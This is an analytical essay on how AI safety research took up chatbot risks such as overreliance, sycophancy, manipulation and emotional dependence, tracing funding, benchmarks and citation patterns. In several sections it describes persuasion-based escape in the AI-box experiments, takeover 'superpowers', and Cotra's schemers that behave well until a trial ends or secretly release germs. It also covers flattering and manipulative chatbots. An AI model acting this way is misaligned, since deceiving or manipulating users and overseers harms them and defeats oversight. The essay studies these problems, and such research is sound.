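A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI included one for GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), and overreliance is the last risk the card covers. OpenAI defined it as what happens when users "excessively trust and depend on the model". Such users may miss mistakes because they stop looking for them, supervise the model too little, or ask about subjects they don't know. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models improved, because mistakes would be harder to detect. It also warned that users might lose important skills, as Bainbridge had said of plant operators 40 years earlier.

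OpenAI used hedging, the cautious phrases a model adds to its answers, as a safeguard. But some of its early studies suggested that hedging could increase overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems careful. The card gives no figures from these studies and does not describe how OpenAI conducted them.

OpenAI did measure other risks. The card reports that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time on a standard set of prompts, and that it responded to requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than its predecessor. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. The card includes no comparable test for overreliance, so a hospital or law firm cannot learn from it how often its staff would accept a wrong answer.

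The safeguards were also poorly suited to overreliance. OpenAI made the model stricter about refusing forbidden requests and less likely to refuse safe ones, partly so that users would not learn to disregard refusals. That addresses false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley had linked to disuse, but it does not help a user who believes a wrong answer. OpenAI also asked companies building products on GPT-4 to tell users to evaluate its output critically. Skitka had given students a similar instruction in the 1990s, and it had no significant effect on their errors.

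A year later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), an alignment research agenda, connected the subject to Skitka's work. It cites a 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues for the two kinds of error in automation bias, along with OpenAI's warning that users stop noticing disclaimers. An omission error originally meant missing an event that the aid did not announce, but the agenda redefines it as a user's choice not to verify a response. The original meaning matters for chatbots too. For instance, if a model leaves a clause out of its summary of a contract, a user could verify every sentence of the summary and still miss the clause.

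### Attachment and flattery

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers emotional dependence much more fully. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and the others included philosophers and researchers from several universities. The chapter on anthropomorphism draws on the experiments of Nass and colleagues and on Gambino and colleagues' revision of their theory. It lists features that may make a system seem human, including the example "I feel lonely when you're not around", which is nearly the same as the companion chatbot's plea.

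One of its entries, "False notions of responsibility", describes users who feel guilty when they cannot meet a chatbot's supposed needs and may compulsively check on it. The evidence comes from Laestadius and colleagues' study of Replika users, published after DeepMind's 2021 list. The chapter also cites a study in which people who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one.

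Gabriel and colleagues treated "sycophancy" and the "yea-sayer effect" as two names for the same thing, although Weidinger and colleagues had used the second only for agreement with stereotypes. Gabriel's group placed sycophancy among harms on "a more distant timescale". They feared a society in which personal assistants tell everyone what they want to hear and people stop trying to understand each other. But machine-learning researchers had already measured sycophancy in existing models, and a sycophantic model can give one person bad advice without fragmenting society.

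The chapter on influence proposed many safeguards, including fewer phrases such as "I feel", limits on memory, reminders to take a break and restrictions on flattery. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that some have drawbacks, since an assistant that remembers less is less useful. They also suggested occasional reminders of what an assistant does not know, which resemble the generic warnings that failed in earlier experiments. They called for research with users to find out what makes people feel pressured.

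### Who listed the risks first

The claim that ethics researchers listed these risks before alignment researchers noticed them is roughly right for overreliance on language models. In a Weights & Biases interview, *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender recalled that she and her colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in about a month for a deadline in October 2020. The paper therefore named automation bias some months before Kenton and colleagues mentioned undue trust and set it aside.

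The order is reversed for manipulation. Kenton and colleagues published nine months before Weidinger and colleagues, who cite them on the dangers of hidden nudging. Kenton and colleagues cited writing from 2002 and 2012 about an AI that persuades its guards to release it. That scenario is far more dramatic than a chatbot that acts needy, but both involve manipulation through conversation.

Neither camp was clearly the first to describe sycophancy. Ajeya Cotra's essay on the subject appeared in September 2021, three months before the DeepMind list. The essay is unlikely to have influenced the list, which Weidinger and colleagues had finished writing that summer and which has no entry for the general problem. Dinan and colleagues also described a narrower effect in 2021. None of the three 2021 papers has an entry for emotional dependence, and the researchers who studied Replika users belonged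 to neither camp.

The two camps also shared members. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel co-wrote the alignment paper. Zachary Kenton co-wrote the ethics list, as did Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debates between AI systems as an alignment method. In the ethics list, Weidinger and colleagues named AI safety among the fields they collected risks from. DeepMind employed both sets of authors, so funding does not separate the two papers well either.

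### From entries to evaluations

A list of harms can give people a shared vocabulary and show where evidence is missing. Weidinger and colleagues also hoped to make the risks "actionable", and noted that benchmarks existed for only some of them. The table compares the entries with the evaluations that followed.

| Risk | Place in the lists | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Entry in 2021, section of the GPT-4 card in 2023 | Experiments with people, such as Chanda and colleagues' in 2026 |
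| Manipulation | Section of Kenton and colleagues' paper in 2021 | Williams and colleagues' training experiment in 2024, with simulated users |
| Sycophancy | Part of an entry on stereotypes in 2021 | Tests by Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues in 2023 |
| Emotional dependence | Discussed by Gabriel and colleagues in 2024 | Four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in 2025 |
| Loss of skills | Mentioned in the GPT-4 card in 2023 | No paper at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, in Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search |

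Researchers tested for sycophancy before overreliance, although the early lists of harms suggested the opposite order. Perez and colleagues could test for sycophancy, and Williams and colleagues for manipulation, without recruiting any users. A test of overreliance needs people who may believe the answer, so it costs more and takes longer. Researchers seem to have started with what was cheaper to measure, regardless of what the lists contained.

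Ibrahim and colleagues were still arguing in 2025 that developers should measure overreliance. In a version of their paper titled *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for overreliance, and counted a case only when three language models all classified it as overreliance. Incident reports can show that overreliance does harm, but not how common it is, since most people who accept a wrong answer never report it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, takes a more direct approach and records how often participants chose to use an AI system's predictions.

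Some entries had no matching evaluation even after researchers began testing chatbots for related behaviour. DarkBench tests whether a model encourages a sense of friendship, but it has no category for drawing out private information, the main concern in the second DeepMind entry. Detecting the guilt that Gabriel and colleagues described would require asking users, but DarkBench's judges read only the chatbot's replies.

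## How AI safety took up these risks

Researchers on AI risk were writing about persuasion by machines and dependence on them well before 2021. They began with thought experiments about superintelligence, which drew little on the research on pilots, computer users and robot pets.

### Persuasion as an escape route

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky ran two experiments to answer people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only exchange messages with a human gatekeeper. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private chat that lasted at least two hours. If he failed to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI, he would pay $10 in the first trial and $20 in the second. Real bribes and tricks with wording did not count, so he could win only if the gatekeeper chose to release the AI, which happened in both trials.

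Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and called the results strictly anecdotal evidence. Without knowing how he won, nobody could design a countermeasure. Unlike a typical chatbot user, the gatekeeper expected an adversary and had resolved to refuse. At most, the experiments showed that a forewarned person can still give in. Five years earlier, Fogg and Nass had found something similar for flattery in a study with 41 participants and a published procedure.

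Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* included persuasion among the skills that an AI could use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, lists six of these "superpowers", including social manipulation, hacking and strategizing. Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if the AI was substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. A companion app that makes a lonely user feel guilty is far below that level, so a researcher who looked only for superpowers would have ignored it.

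The summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, published in Science in December 2025, give his objection some support. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), training and prompting techniques affected persuasiveness more than model size did. A developer can therefore use these techniques to make a fairly ordinary model more persuasive.

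In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) considered an AI that can only answer questions, much like a chatbot. He warned that people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering or, less dramatically, might become dependent on the AI. He could have meant either overreliance or emotional dependence. His warning came eight years before DeepMind's list of harms.

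### People as judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), from OpenAI, was the first prominent call for AI safety researchers to study people. Irving and Askell noted that developers planned to train AI systems on human judgments. If people judge badly, the system learns the wrong thing, however good the machine learning is.

Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that the more convincing argument is also the true one. A judge who can follow an argument and check a few facts might reach correct answers that she could not have found alone. But if she accepts whatever confirms her opinions, the systems will learn to exploit that.

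Irving and Askell pointed out that voting can make a group's judgment either better or worse than that of its members. If each of 11 independent judges is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time. So when most raters prefer a flattering falsehood, hiring more of them makes the majority more likely to choose it.

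The language models of 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique from HCI, in which a person plays the part of a machine, though in their version everyone would know the debaters were people. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not realise it. In a second debate, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert.

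Irving and Askell came close to describing sycophancy when they warned that a system trained on people's judgments might learn no standard of truth beyond the answers those people prefer. But they were studying people as a source of training data. They described their aim as engineering, so they were free to train the judges and remove those who still gave poor data. Human factors researchers had mostly worked on a different problem, which was how to protect careless users who can't be dismissed like raters.

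Irving and Askell wrote that they could not specify all the experiments they needed because they lacked experience outside machine learning. In their announcement on OpenAI's website, they said the company was hiring full-time social scientists to continue the work. Few such jobs followed. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a computational cognitive scientist who had spent years looking for a role in the field estimated that it offered perhaps zero to two a year. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

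Psychologists' methods were still new in some of this work several years later. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommended practice trials for raters, which are routine in psychology. They also questioned an earlier study of text summaries, in which researchers agreed on 73 percent of judgments at first and 95 percent after discussion. They pointed out that the higher figure need not mean better judgments, because people in groups may agree to conform, as psychologists had known since the 1930s.

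Irving and Askell's approach now has government funding. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda in AISI's Alignment Project, is about how to reduce the errors that limited attention, bias and faulty reasoning introduce into training. This could reduce sycophancy at its source, but it would not directly help a nurse who accepts a wrong answer from a finished product.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

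The safety field took the word "sycophancy" from Ajeya Cotra's September 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and the essay appeared on her colleague Holden Karnofsky's blog. She compared training a model to hiring an employee. Developers search for a program that performs well, but they see little of why it does.

In her analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who sincerely want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term or follow the letter of the instructions, regardless of the long-term consequences. Others are schemers, who want the money and power for themselves.

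The child can ask the applicants to explain their plans, but will choose the plan that sounds best to an eight-year-old. If the child hires whoever makes the decisions an eight-year-old would make, that person would ruin the company. A trial period is no safer, because a sycophant can make the results look good and a schemer can behave well until it ends.

Cotra supported the analogy with an example from image recognition. A network learns to recognise "thneebs" from pictures in which every thneeb is red and has the same shape. People would go by shape, but networks usually go by colour. Both rules classify every training picture correctly, so the score doesn't favour either.

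Helpful behaviour and behaviour that gets approval can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose evaluators judge correctly in 95 of every 100 cases and disapprove of the best action in the other five. A model that always takes the best action gets approval 95 times, while a model that always does what the evaluators will approve gets it 100 times. Both models look helpful when the evaluators are right, but training on approval favours the second.

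Cotra expected this to become dangerous in powerful systems. An AI financial adviser might put customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model might secretly release germs so it could quickly produce the cure. People might discover such behaviour and punish it in training, but Cotra doubted they could tell whether the model had become honest or learned to hide what it was doing.

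She also explained why others were less worried. Optimists thought that advanced models might have no long-term goals, and some found the analogy too anthropomorphic. Optimists also expected that a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check would probably stay honest on questions people cannot check. Honesty might be like colour in her example, the pattern that training finds first. The later experiments on sycophancy are relevant to this dispute because assistants that could name the author of a poem still went along with a user who named the wrong one, though this does not show that the assistants wanted approval.

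Cotra's sycophants and today's flattering chatbots are therefore related but different. Cotra defined sycophants by their motive and worried about catastrophic deception. Sharma and colleagues cited both Cotra and Perez and colleagues for the term, and kept some of the motive by defining sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. But they measured behaviour, such as kinder comments on a poem that the user liked. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later post on the same blog as Cotra's, described sycophants as people who just want to make you happy in the short run. That description fits a flattering chatbot better than it fits the germ-releasing model.

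### Money and mandates

Several funders supported Sharma and colleagues' early research on sycophancy, according to their paper's acknowledgements. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic. Meg Tong, an independent researcher, conducted the main tests of the assistants. The MATS Program, which trains people for careers in AI safety, paid her for part of the project. Open Philanthropy helped pay for computing, OpenAI gave free access to its models, and a UK research council supported Mrinank Sharma, the lead author. The paper gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much the work depended on philanthropy. Sharma and colleagues also thanked Cotra for comments.

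Researchers tested five commercial assistants two years after her essay. Research on the other three risks got comparable support later, much of it from governments and companies.

AISI has the broadest programme. Its publications include a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like (September 2024) and one on whether chatbots misinform voters (September 2025). The institute's research agenda dates from 6 May 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The institute had recently replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name to reflect a focus on serious risks, yet UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reports that the agenda included human influence and societal resilience. By 2026, a job advertisement for its Human Influence team listed manipulation, advice-giving, anthropomorphism, sycophancy and people's relationships with AI among the team's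 subjects.

The team's studies have involved nearly 100,000 people. Gausen reported in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people in the longer studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and that emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. This pattern resembles addiction, though it is not enough for a diagnosis. People became most attached to AI that acted moderately eager for a relationship, so a safety test designed to catch extreme neediness could miss the version that users find hardest to leave.

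The institute has also offered grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic AI safety", which concerns the people and institutions around a model as well as the model. In December 2025, OpenAI announced up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, about 0.6 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year.

The largest philanthropic call for proposals in this period mostly left these subjects out. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research across 21 areas. One area, "reward hacking of human oversight", covered models that exploit the mistakes of the people who judge them, so a study of sycophancy could have qualified. No area covered users who trust a model too much or become attached to it. The call was only for technical research, so Open Philanthropy might still have funded such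 work elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, has a section on human autonomy, which the previous year's edition lacked. The section mentions automation bias (the human factors researchers' own term) and the weakening of critical thinking. It also reports that a small share of companion-app users show signs of increased loneliness and reduced social contact. The report puts this section under systemic risks and deliberate manipulation under malicious use. On the scale used here this is a mention, but governments are likely to read it.

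### From mention to release test

The table gives an early example of each level of adoption within AI safety.

| Risk | Mention | Benchmark | Funded research | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Armstrong, 2013 | None in general use | Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025 | No clear date |
| Sycophancy | Cotra, 2021 | Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, 2022; OpenAI, 2025 |
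| Manipulation | Yudkowsky, 2002 | DarkBench, 2025 | Williams and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 (persuasion only) |
| Emotional dependence | Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | DarkBench, 2025 (in part) | OpenAI and MIT, 2025 | OpenAI, announced in 2025 |

Companies began testing their models for sycophancy at different times. Anthropic says it began evaluating Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before the first public release. OpenAI admitted on 2 May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that its release process did not include such a test, although its researchers were studying the subject. It promised to add one, and its report on GPT-5 that August included sycophancy scores. OpenAI's case shows that a company can study a problem for years without using that research to decide whether a model is ready for release.

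Persuasion became an official concern earlier, when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 made it one of four dangers to measure before release. The company reported results for GPT-4o in 2024. The tests were mainly about changing political opinions, so they would not have caught a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, but only for models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

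In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Such tests usually score the model's replies, so they can show whether the model encourages dependence but not whether users become dependent.

Researchers have studied overreliance the longest of the four risks, and AI safety has taken it up the least. Developers publish how often their models make factual errors, but they also need to know how often people accept those errors.

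### Two explanations of the delay

Critics can point to a shared outlook among funders and researchers. Someone who worked for the field's biggest funder wrote an essay about sycophancy, and a funded experiment soon followed. This was not improper, but an aviation psychologist with an equally good idea about chatbots would not have had those connections. Much of the field's discussion also took place on blogs. In their literature survey *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) warned that this makes it harder to share ideas and easier to reinvent them.

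The same survey suggests a preference for technical subjects. Its searches covered 11 areas, including reward hacking, privacy and interruptibility (the ability to stop a system safely), but not human factors. Juric and colleagues did call for more research on human trust, but put it under AI ethics. The DeepMind applicant's interviews also fit this pattern, though they are a single anecdote.

The alternative explanation is that funders divided the work sensibly. NASA, universities and computer companies already paid for research on how people use machines, while very few people worked on controlling superhuman AI. If superhuman AI could kill everyone, an extra million dollars might well have done more good if spent on controlling it. There were also few users to protect before ChatGPT. Even the social scientist who was looking for a job doubted the match, writing that experiments designed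 to imitate AI systems did not sound like fun because they were not really about understanding people.

This argument is a good defence of the choices made in 2016, but it is weaker for those made after 2021, because a discipline can have many researchers without any of them studying the new problem. Weidinger and colleagues had already described research on people's use of powerful chatbots as sparse.

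Funders also sought work in some fields that were already busy. By 2019, according to Juric and colleagues, research was growing strongly on both interpretability, which tries to explain how models reach their outputs, and robustness to deliberate attacks. In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for more work on both. A funder could reply, perhaps rightly, that these subjects matter for extreme risks. In that case, the number of people already in the field was not the deciding factor, and the funder would have to defend its judgment that overreliance matters less.

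Grant records would be the best evidence of why the work was divided this way. If they show that funders estimated what others were spending on human factors and then decided to stay out, the division was deliberate. If nobody made such an estimate, neglectedness looks more like a justification found afterwards. Rejected applications would also help, particularly pairs that addressed the same risk at similar cost, one by testing models and the other by testing people. If reviewers judged both equally relevant to extreme risk but still usually chose the tests on models, a preference for technical work would be the better explanation.

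## Whether AI safety papers cite the earlier work

Reference lists are easier to obtain than rejected grant applications. They show which earlier works researchers chose to cite, but not everything the researchers had read.

### What the reference lists contain

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 40 works in their 2023 paper on sycophancy, but none is about flattery or ingratiation, by people or by computers. They credit the idea to Cotra's essay and to the 2022 tests by Perez and colleagues. Only five of the cited works date from before 2017, and all five concern statistical methods.

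They did look outside machine learning when they needed to. They took some of the misconceptions they used from a podcast that debunks health fads. They cited a psychology journal and the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* on the mistakes that paid raters make. The latter had published Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment in 1997. Amanda Askell, who had argued in 2019 that AI safety needs social scientists, was a co-author but not a core contributor.

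By contrast, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, cite five studies of computers that flatter, from Fogg and Nass's experiment to a 2010 study. Du and colleagues are communication scholars, so they are citing their own field. They use these studies to work out how a language model differs from a human flatterer. A skilled human creates openings for praise, while a model mostly waits for the user to express a view. People also often flatter in front of others, who may ridicule them for it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's reply.

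The table compares these two papers with six others from 2024 to 2026. All eight deal with at least one of the four risks. They are not a random sample, and some were included because they engage with older research, so they cannot show how often the field cites such work. The entries for Sharma, Cheng, and Chalkidis and Søgaard are based on complete reference lists, while the other entries give examples of what each paper cites.

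| Paper | Main subject | Older work cited | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | Sycophancy | None on flattery | Nothing |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | AI assistants | Nass and colleagues' experiments, and the revision of their theory | An account of why people treat assistants as people |
| *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 | Alignment, including overreliance | Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | Two kinds of error in automation bias |
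| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025 | Overreliance | Parasuraman and Riley, 1997 | The distinction between misuse and disuse |
| Kran and colleagues, 2025 | Manipulation | Brignull, Gray and Mathur | The idea of dark patterns |
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | Sycophancy | Fogg and Nass, 1997, and later studies | A comparison of human and machine flattery |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Sycophancy | Quintanar, 1982; Gordon, 1996 | Support for two points about trust and objectivity |
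| Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026 | Loss of skills, addiction | Lee and See, 2004 | A definition of excessive trust |

Citation habits seem to have changed over time. The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues did not mention human factors, and Kenton and colleagues' 2021 paper on language agents cited neither Fogg nor the research on dark patterns. The paper by Sharma and colleagues fits this pattern. From 2024, papers with close ties to AI safety cite older work, including one supported by the Long-Term Future Fund (Kran and colleagues) and one with authors from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (Ibrahim and colleagues). The complaint that AI safety researchers ignore earlier disciplines therefore seems fairer for the years up to 2023 than for the years since, though these papers are too few to establish a trend.

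Newer papers can still omit the most relevant study. In their October 2025 preprint on personal advice, Cheng and colleagues cite an obscure 1982 dissertation on the computer as a "social stimulus", but not Fogg and Nass. Five of the six authors worked at Stanford, as Fogg and Nass had in the 1990s. The omission affects the preprint's discussion of remedies, which suggests that people may stop preferring sycophancy once they can see it, much as they lose trust in a confidant who turns out to be insincere. The preprint cites Gordon's 1996 review of ingratiation for this comparison, but Fogg and Nass's experiment is more relevant because it tested people who knew a computer's praise was empty.

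Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI researchers overlook the loss of skills. Their paper does not cite Parasuraman, Skitka or Bainbridge, who described this loss in 1983. It does cite an 1881 book on nervous exhaustion to show how long people have worried about machinery's effects on the mind.

### A precedent from explainable AI

Researchers had already checked reference lists this way in another part of AI. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suspected that people who build systems to explain an AI's decisions were ignoring what psychologists and philosophers knew about explanation. To avoid picking papers that suited their argument, they took them from a reading list on a workshop's website. The organisers had asked the community for suggestions, and Miller and colleagues had contributed none.

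The list had 23 entries. They left out one, a survey of explanation research in cognitive science, and judged five others to be off topic. They then scored the references in the remaining 17:

- 0 if the paper cited no relevant social science.
- 1 if it cited at least one work that was mainly about how people explain things, tested its claims on people, and either appeared outside computer science or contributed to understanding explanation in general.
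- 2 if it also derived its method of generating explanations from such research.

Eleven papers scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The score of 2 depended on a reference that Miller and colleagues could not find. Their table shows that five of the 16 papers (31 percent) had relevant references, although their text mentions only four. Even if the reading list had been a random sample of the field, a result from so few papers would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 14 and 56 percent.

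Miller and colleagues also recorded whether each paper had evaluated its explanations with data from human behaviour. Four of the 14 papers to which the question applied had done so. This score is separate from the one for citing psychology, since researchers can do either without the other.

Someone could repeat this exercise for the four risks, using the reading list of an AI safety course, but they would need a comparison group, which the 2017 survey lacked. Without one, a low score could just mean that people who write about computers rarely cite old work. The dates in Sharma and colleagues' list suggest this. If recent HCI papers on chatbots also seldom cited experiments from the 1990s, the age of the research would explain the gap better than a divide between disciplines. Having two people score each paper would also help, because deciding whether a method derives from a cited work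 takes judgment.

### How many conference papers concern users

Counting papers by subject avoids having to interpret citations, but the result depends on how researchers define the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for keywords and counted 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025. Their published terms for the loss of skills are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and those for addiction include "addictive", "dopamine", "dependence" and "over-reliance". They found no papers on the loss of skills and only two on addiction. One of these, about when to suggest that users take a break, dates from 2023, so at most one of the ten papers from 2025 was about addiction.

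A literal search for "over-reliance" would miss "overreliance", the spelling in the title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper. The published search terms also leave out "automation bias", "attachment" and "companion". Other terms are too broad. For example, "dependence" has a technical meaning in statistics. Chalkidis and Søgaard used more specific phrases for the conference papers to reduce false matches, but there were too many papers to check the results by hand. They describe their result as a general trend rather than a precise number.

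The choice of conferences probably affected the count as much as the choice of keywords. The paper's search covered the main conferences on machine learning and language processing, and separately one on fairness and accountability. The paper also discusses a survey of how AI affects knowledge workers' critical thinking, which appeared at the main human-computer interaction conference, outside the search. The count therefore reflects what machine-learning researchers publish at their own conferences, while much of the research on users appears elsewhere.

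Even so, errors in the search are unlikely to reverse the conclusion. If the search had missed nine of every ten relevant papers, the true number for 2025 would be about 100, or 5 percent of the roughly 2,000 papers on AI safety. The technical reports and system cards of seven AI developers showed a similar imbalance, and those matches, unlike the ones in the search, were checked by hand.

A larger count, from November 2026, used a language model instead of keywords. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) mainly asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers they studied named these communities in its abstract. They also recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Only 246 of the safety papers (11.3 percent) did, compared with 78 percent of 4,226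 AI ethics papers.

| Subfield of AI safety | Papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5% |
| Resistance to deliberate attacks | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 22% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 26% |
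| Auditing by developers or outsiders | 13 | 46% |

Interpretability papers greatly lower the share of safety papers that mention harm to people, which is about 16 percent without them. A paper on how a network stores facts may have little reason to mention anyone it could hurt, so the omission is less significant than it would be in a paper on training chatbots.

An abstract can also leave out a harm that is central to the research. Sharma and colleagues' abstract describes assistants that tell users what they already believe at the expense of the truth, but it does not mention anyone being harmed. The paper would therefore probably count as mentioning no harm to people, even though it studies how assistants mislead their users.

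The definitions also explain part of the difference between safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. General references to catastrophe did not count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing a pandemic could be classified as not addressing harm. They chose this narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in their safety frameworks. A second language model gave the same answer on harm to people for 85 percent of the papers, which suggests the labels are reasonably consistent but doesn't show whether the definition is a good one.

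Silva and Oduro's figures on method are more useful here, because overreliance and dependence are hard to measure without studying users. About 1 percent of the 2,182 safety papers, or about two dozen over six years, studied people, compared with about 10 percent of ethics papers. Automated measures were used in 94 percent of safety papers.

Only 28 papers in this collection were about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the rest examined how models work, how to attack them or how to train them. A focus on catastrophes therefore does not seem to explain why safety researchers neglected users in these papers. The count does not show that they gave extreme risks little attention overall, because the collection leaves out preprints, blogs and company reports, where they publish much of that work.

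### Who writes with whom

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller examined collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and linked coauthors. About 83 percent of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The separation was weaker when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels or rewired the network.

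Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two camps. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links that stayed within a camp to about 91 percent. If these authors changed jobs or subjects, the two camps might have little contact left.

The division between individual researchers is less clear. Roytburg and Miller kept only authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of those had work that matched keywords from both safety and ethics. Shared vocabulary is a weak form of contact, since one keyword could put an author in the mixed group, but it suggests that many researchers know something of the other field's concerns.

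Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. That was sensible for their question, because writing a paper together requires more engagement than adding a reference. Co-authorship works less well for tracing the influence of older research, since a chatbot researcher can learn from Bainbridge's 1983 paper without working with her. None of the 12 conferences specialises in human factors or HCI, so the study measures a related divide but cannot show how far safety researchers are from the disciplines that studied pilots and computer users.

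### What a missing citation means

The simplest explanation for a missing citation is that the researchers did not know the work. Lack of space is a weak explanation for why Sharma and colleagues did not cite Fogg and Nass, since their reference list includes a podcast. But they may have known of the experiment and considered it irrelevant, since it could not explain why training produces sycophancy.

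In one test, Sharma and colleagues had people judge replies to somebody else's misconception, because they expected this to make the judgments more reliable. Older research on flattery might have improved the test. Studies of ingratiation compare the person being flattered with onlookers, and the same comparison here would have meant also testing people who held the misconception themselves.

Researchers who cite none of the older literature can also do good work. Miller and colleagues gave a score of 0 to a paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that they considered remarkable. Ribeiro and colleagues had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations. Similarly, a chatbot developer who carefully studied users could rediscover much of what Skitka found, though reading her report would be faster.

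A citation can also give the false impression that a paper has engaged with earlier work. *Foundational Challenges* cites Skitka and colleagues but changes the meaning of an omission error, so readers may not get the original idea. Miller and colleagues found that explainable-AI researchers sometimes built on two theories of explanation that philosophers and psychologists had since abandoned. A researcher who cites only the classics may repeat ideas that the original discipline has corrected.

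Du and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Nass and colleagues when they suggest that people may mindlessly treat chatbots as social actors. They do not cite Heyselaar's failed replication of the politeness experiment or the revision of the theory by Gambino and colleagues. Their cautious wording makes the omission less serious, but they seem unaware of the most important doubts about this older work.

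Ideas can also spread through indirect citations. Cheng and colleagues do not cite Kim and Sundar's work on mindless anthropomorphism, but they do cite the 2021 DeepMind list of harms, which includes it, so a reader could learn of it that way. Other early work is easier to miss. Cheng and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who do not cite the flattery experiments of the 1990s, so a later author who follows only the most prominent papers may never find those experiments.

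Reference lists are therefore better evidence of contact between fields than of what was lost without it. To estimate the loss, someone would have to identify a finding, show that it applies to chatbots, and name the decision it would have changed. Cheng and colleagues' suggestion about making sycophancy visible comes close to meeting these conditions.

### Citations in the other direction

Human factors researchers could be just as slow to cite research on language models. The standard reviews are too old to show whether they are, because Lee and See wrote in 2004 and Parasuraman and Manzey in 2010, long before anyone measured sycophancy in a model. A fair check would be whether human factors reviews published since 2024 cite Perez, Sharma or later research that builds on their work.

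Du and colleagues write that human factors and HCI researchers tend to treat sycophancy as a usability or design flaw, but the only source they cite for this is DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues, which an AI-risk fund helped pay for. They would probably have cited a human factors paper on sycophancy if they had known of one. One omission in a paper about communication is weak evidence, though, and they may not have searched the human factors literature closely.

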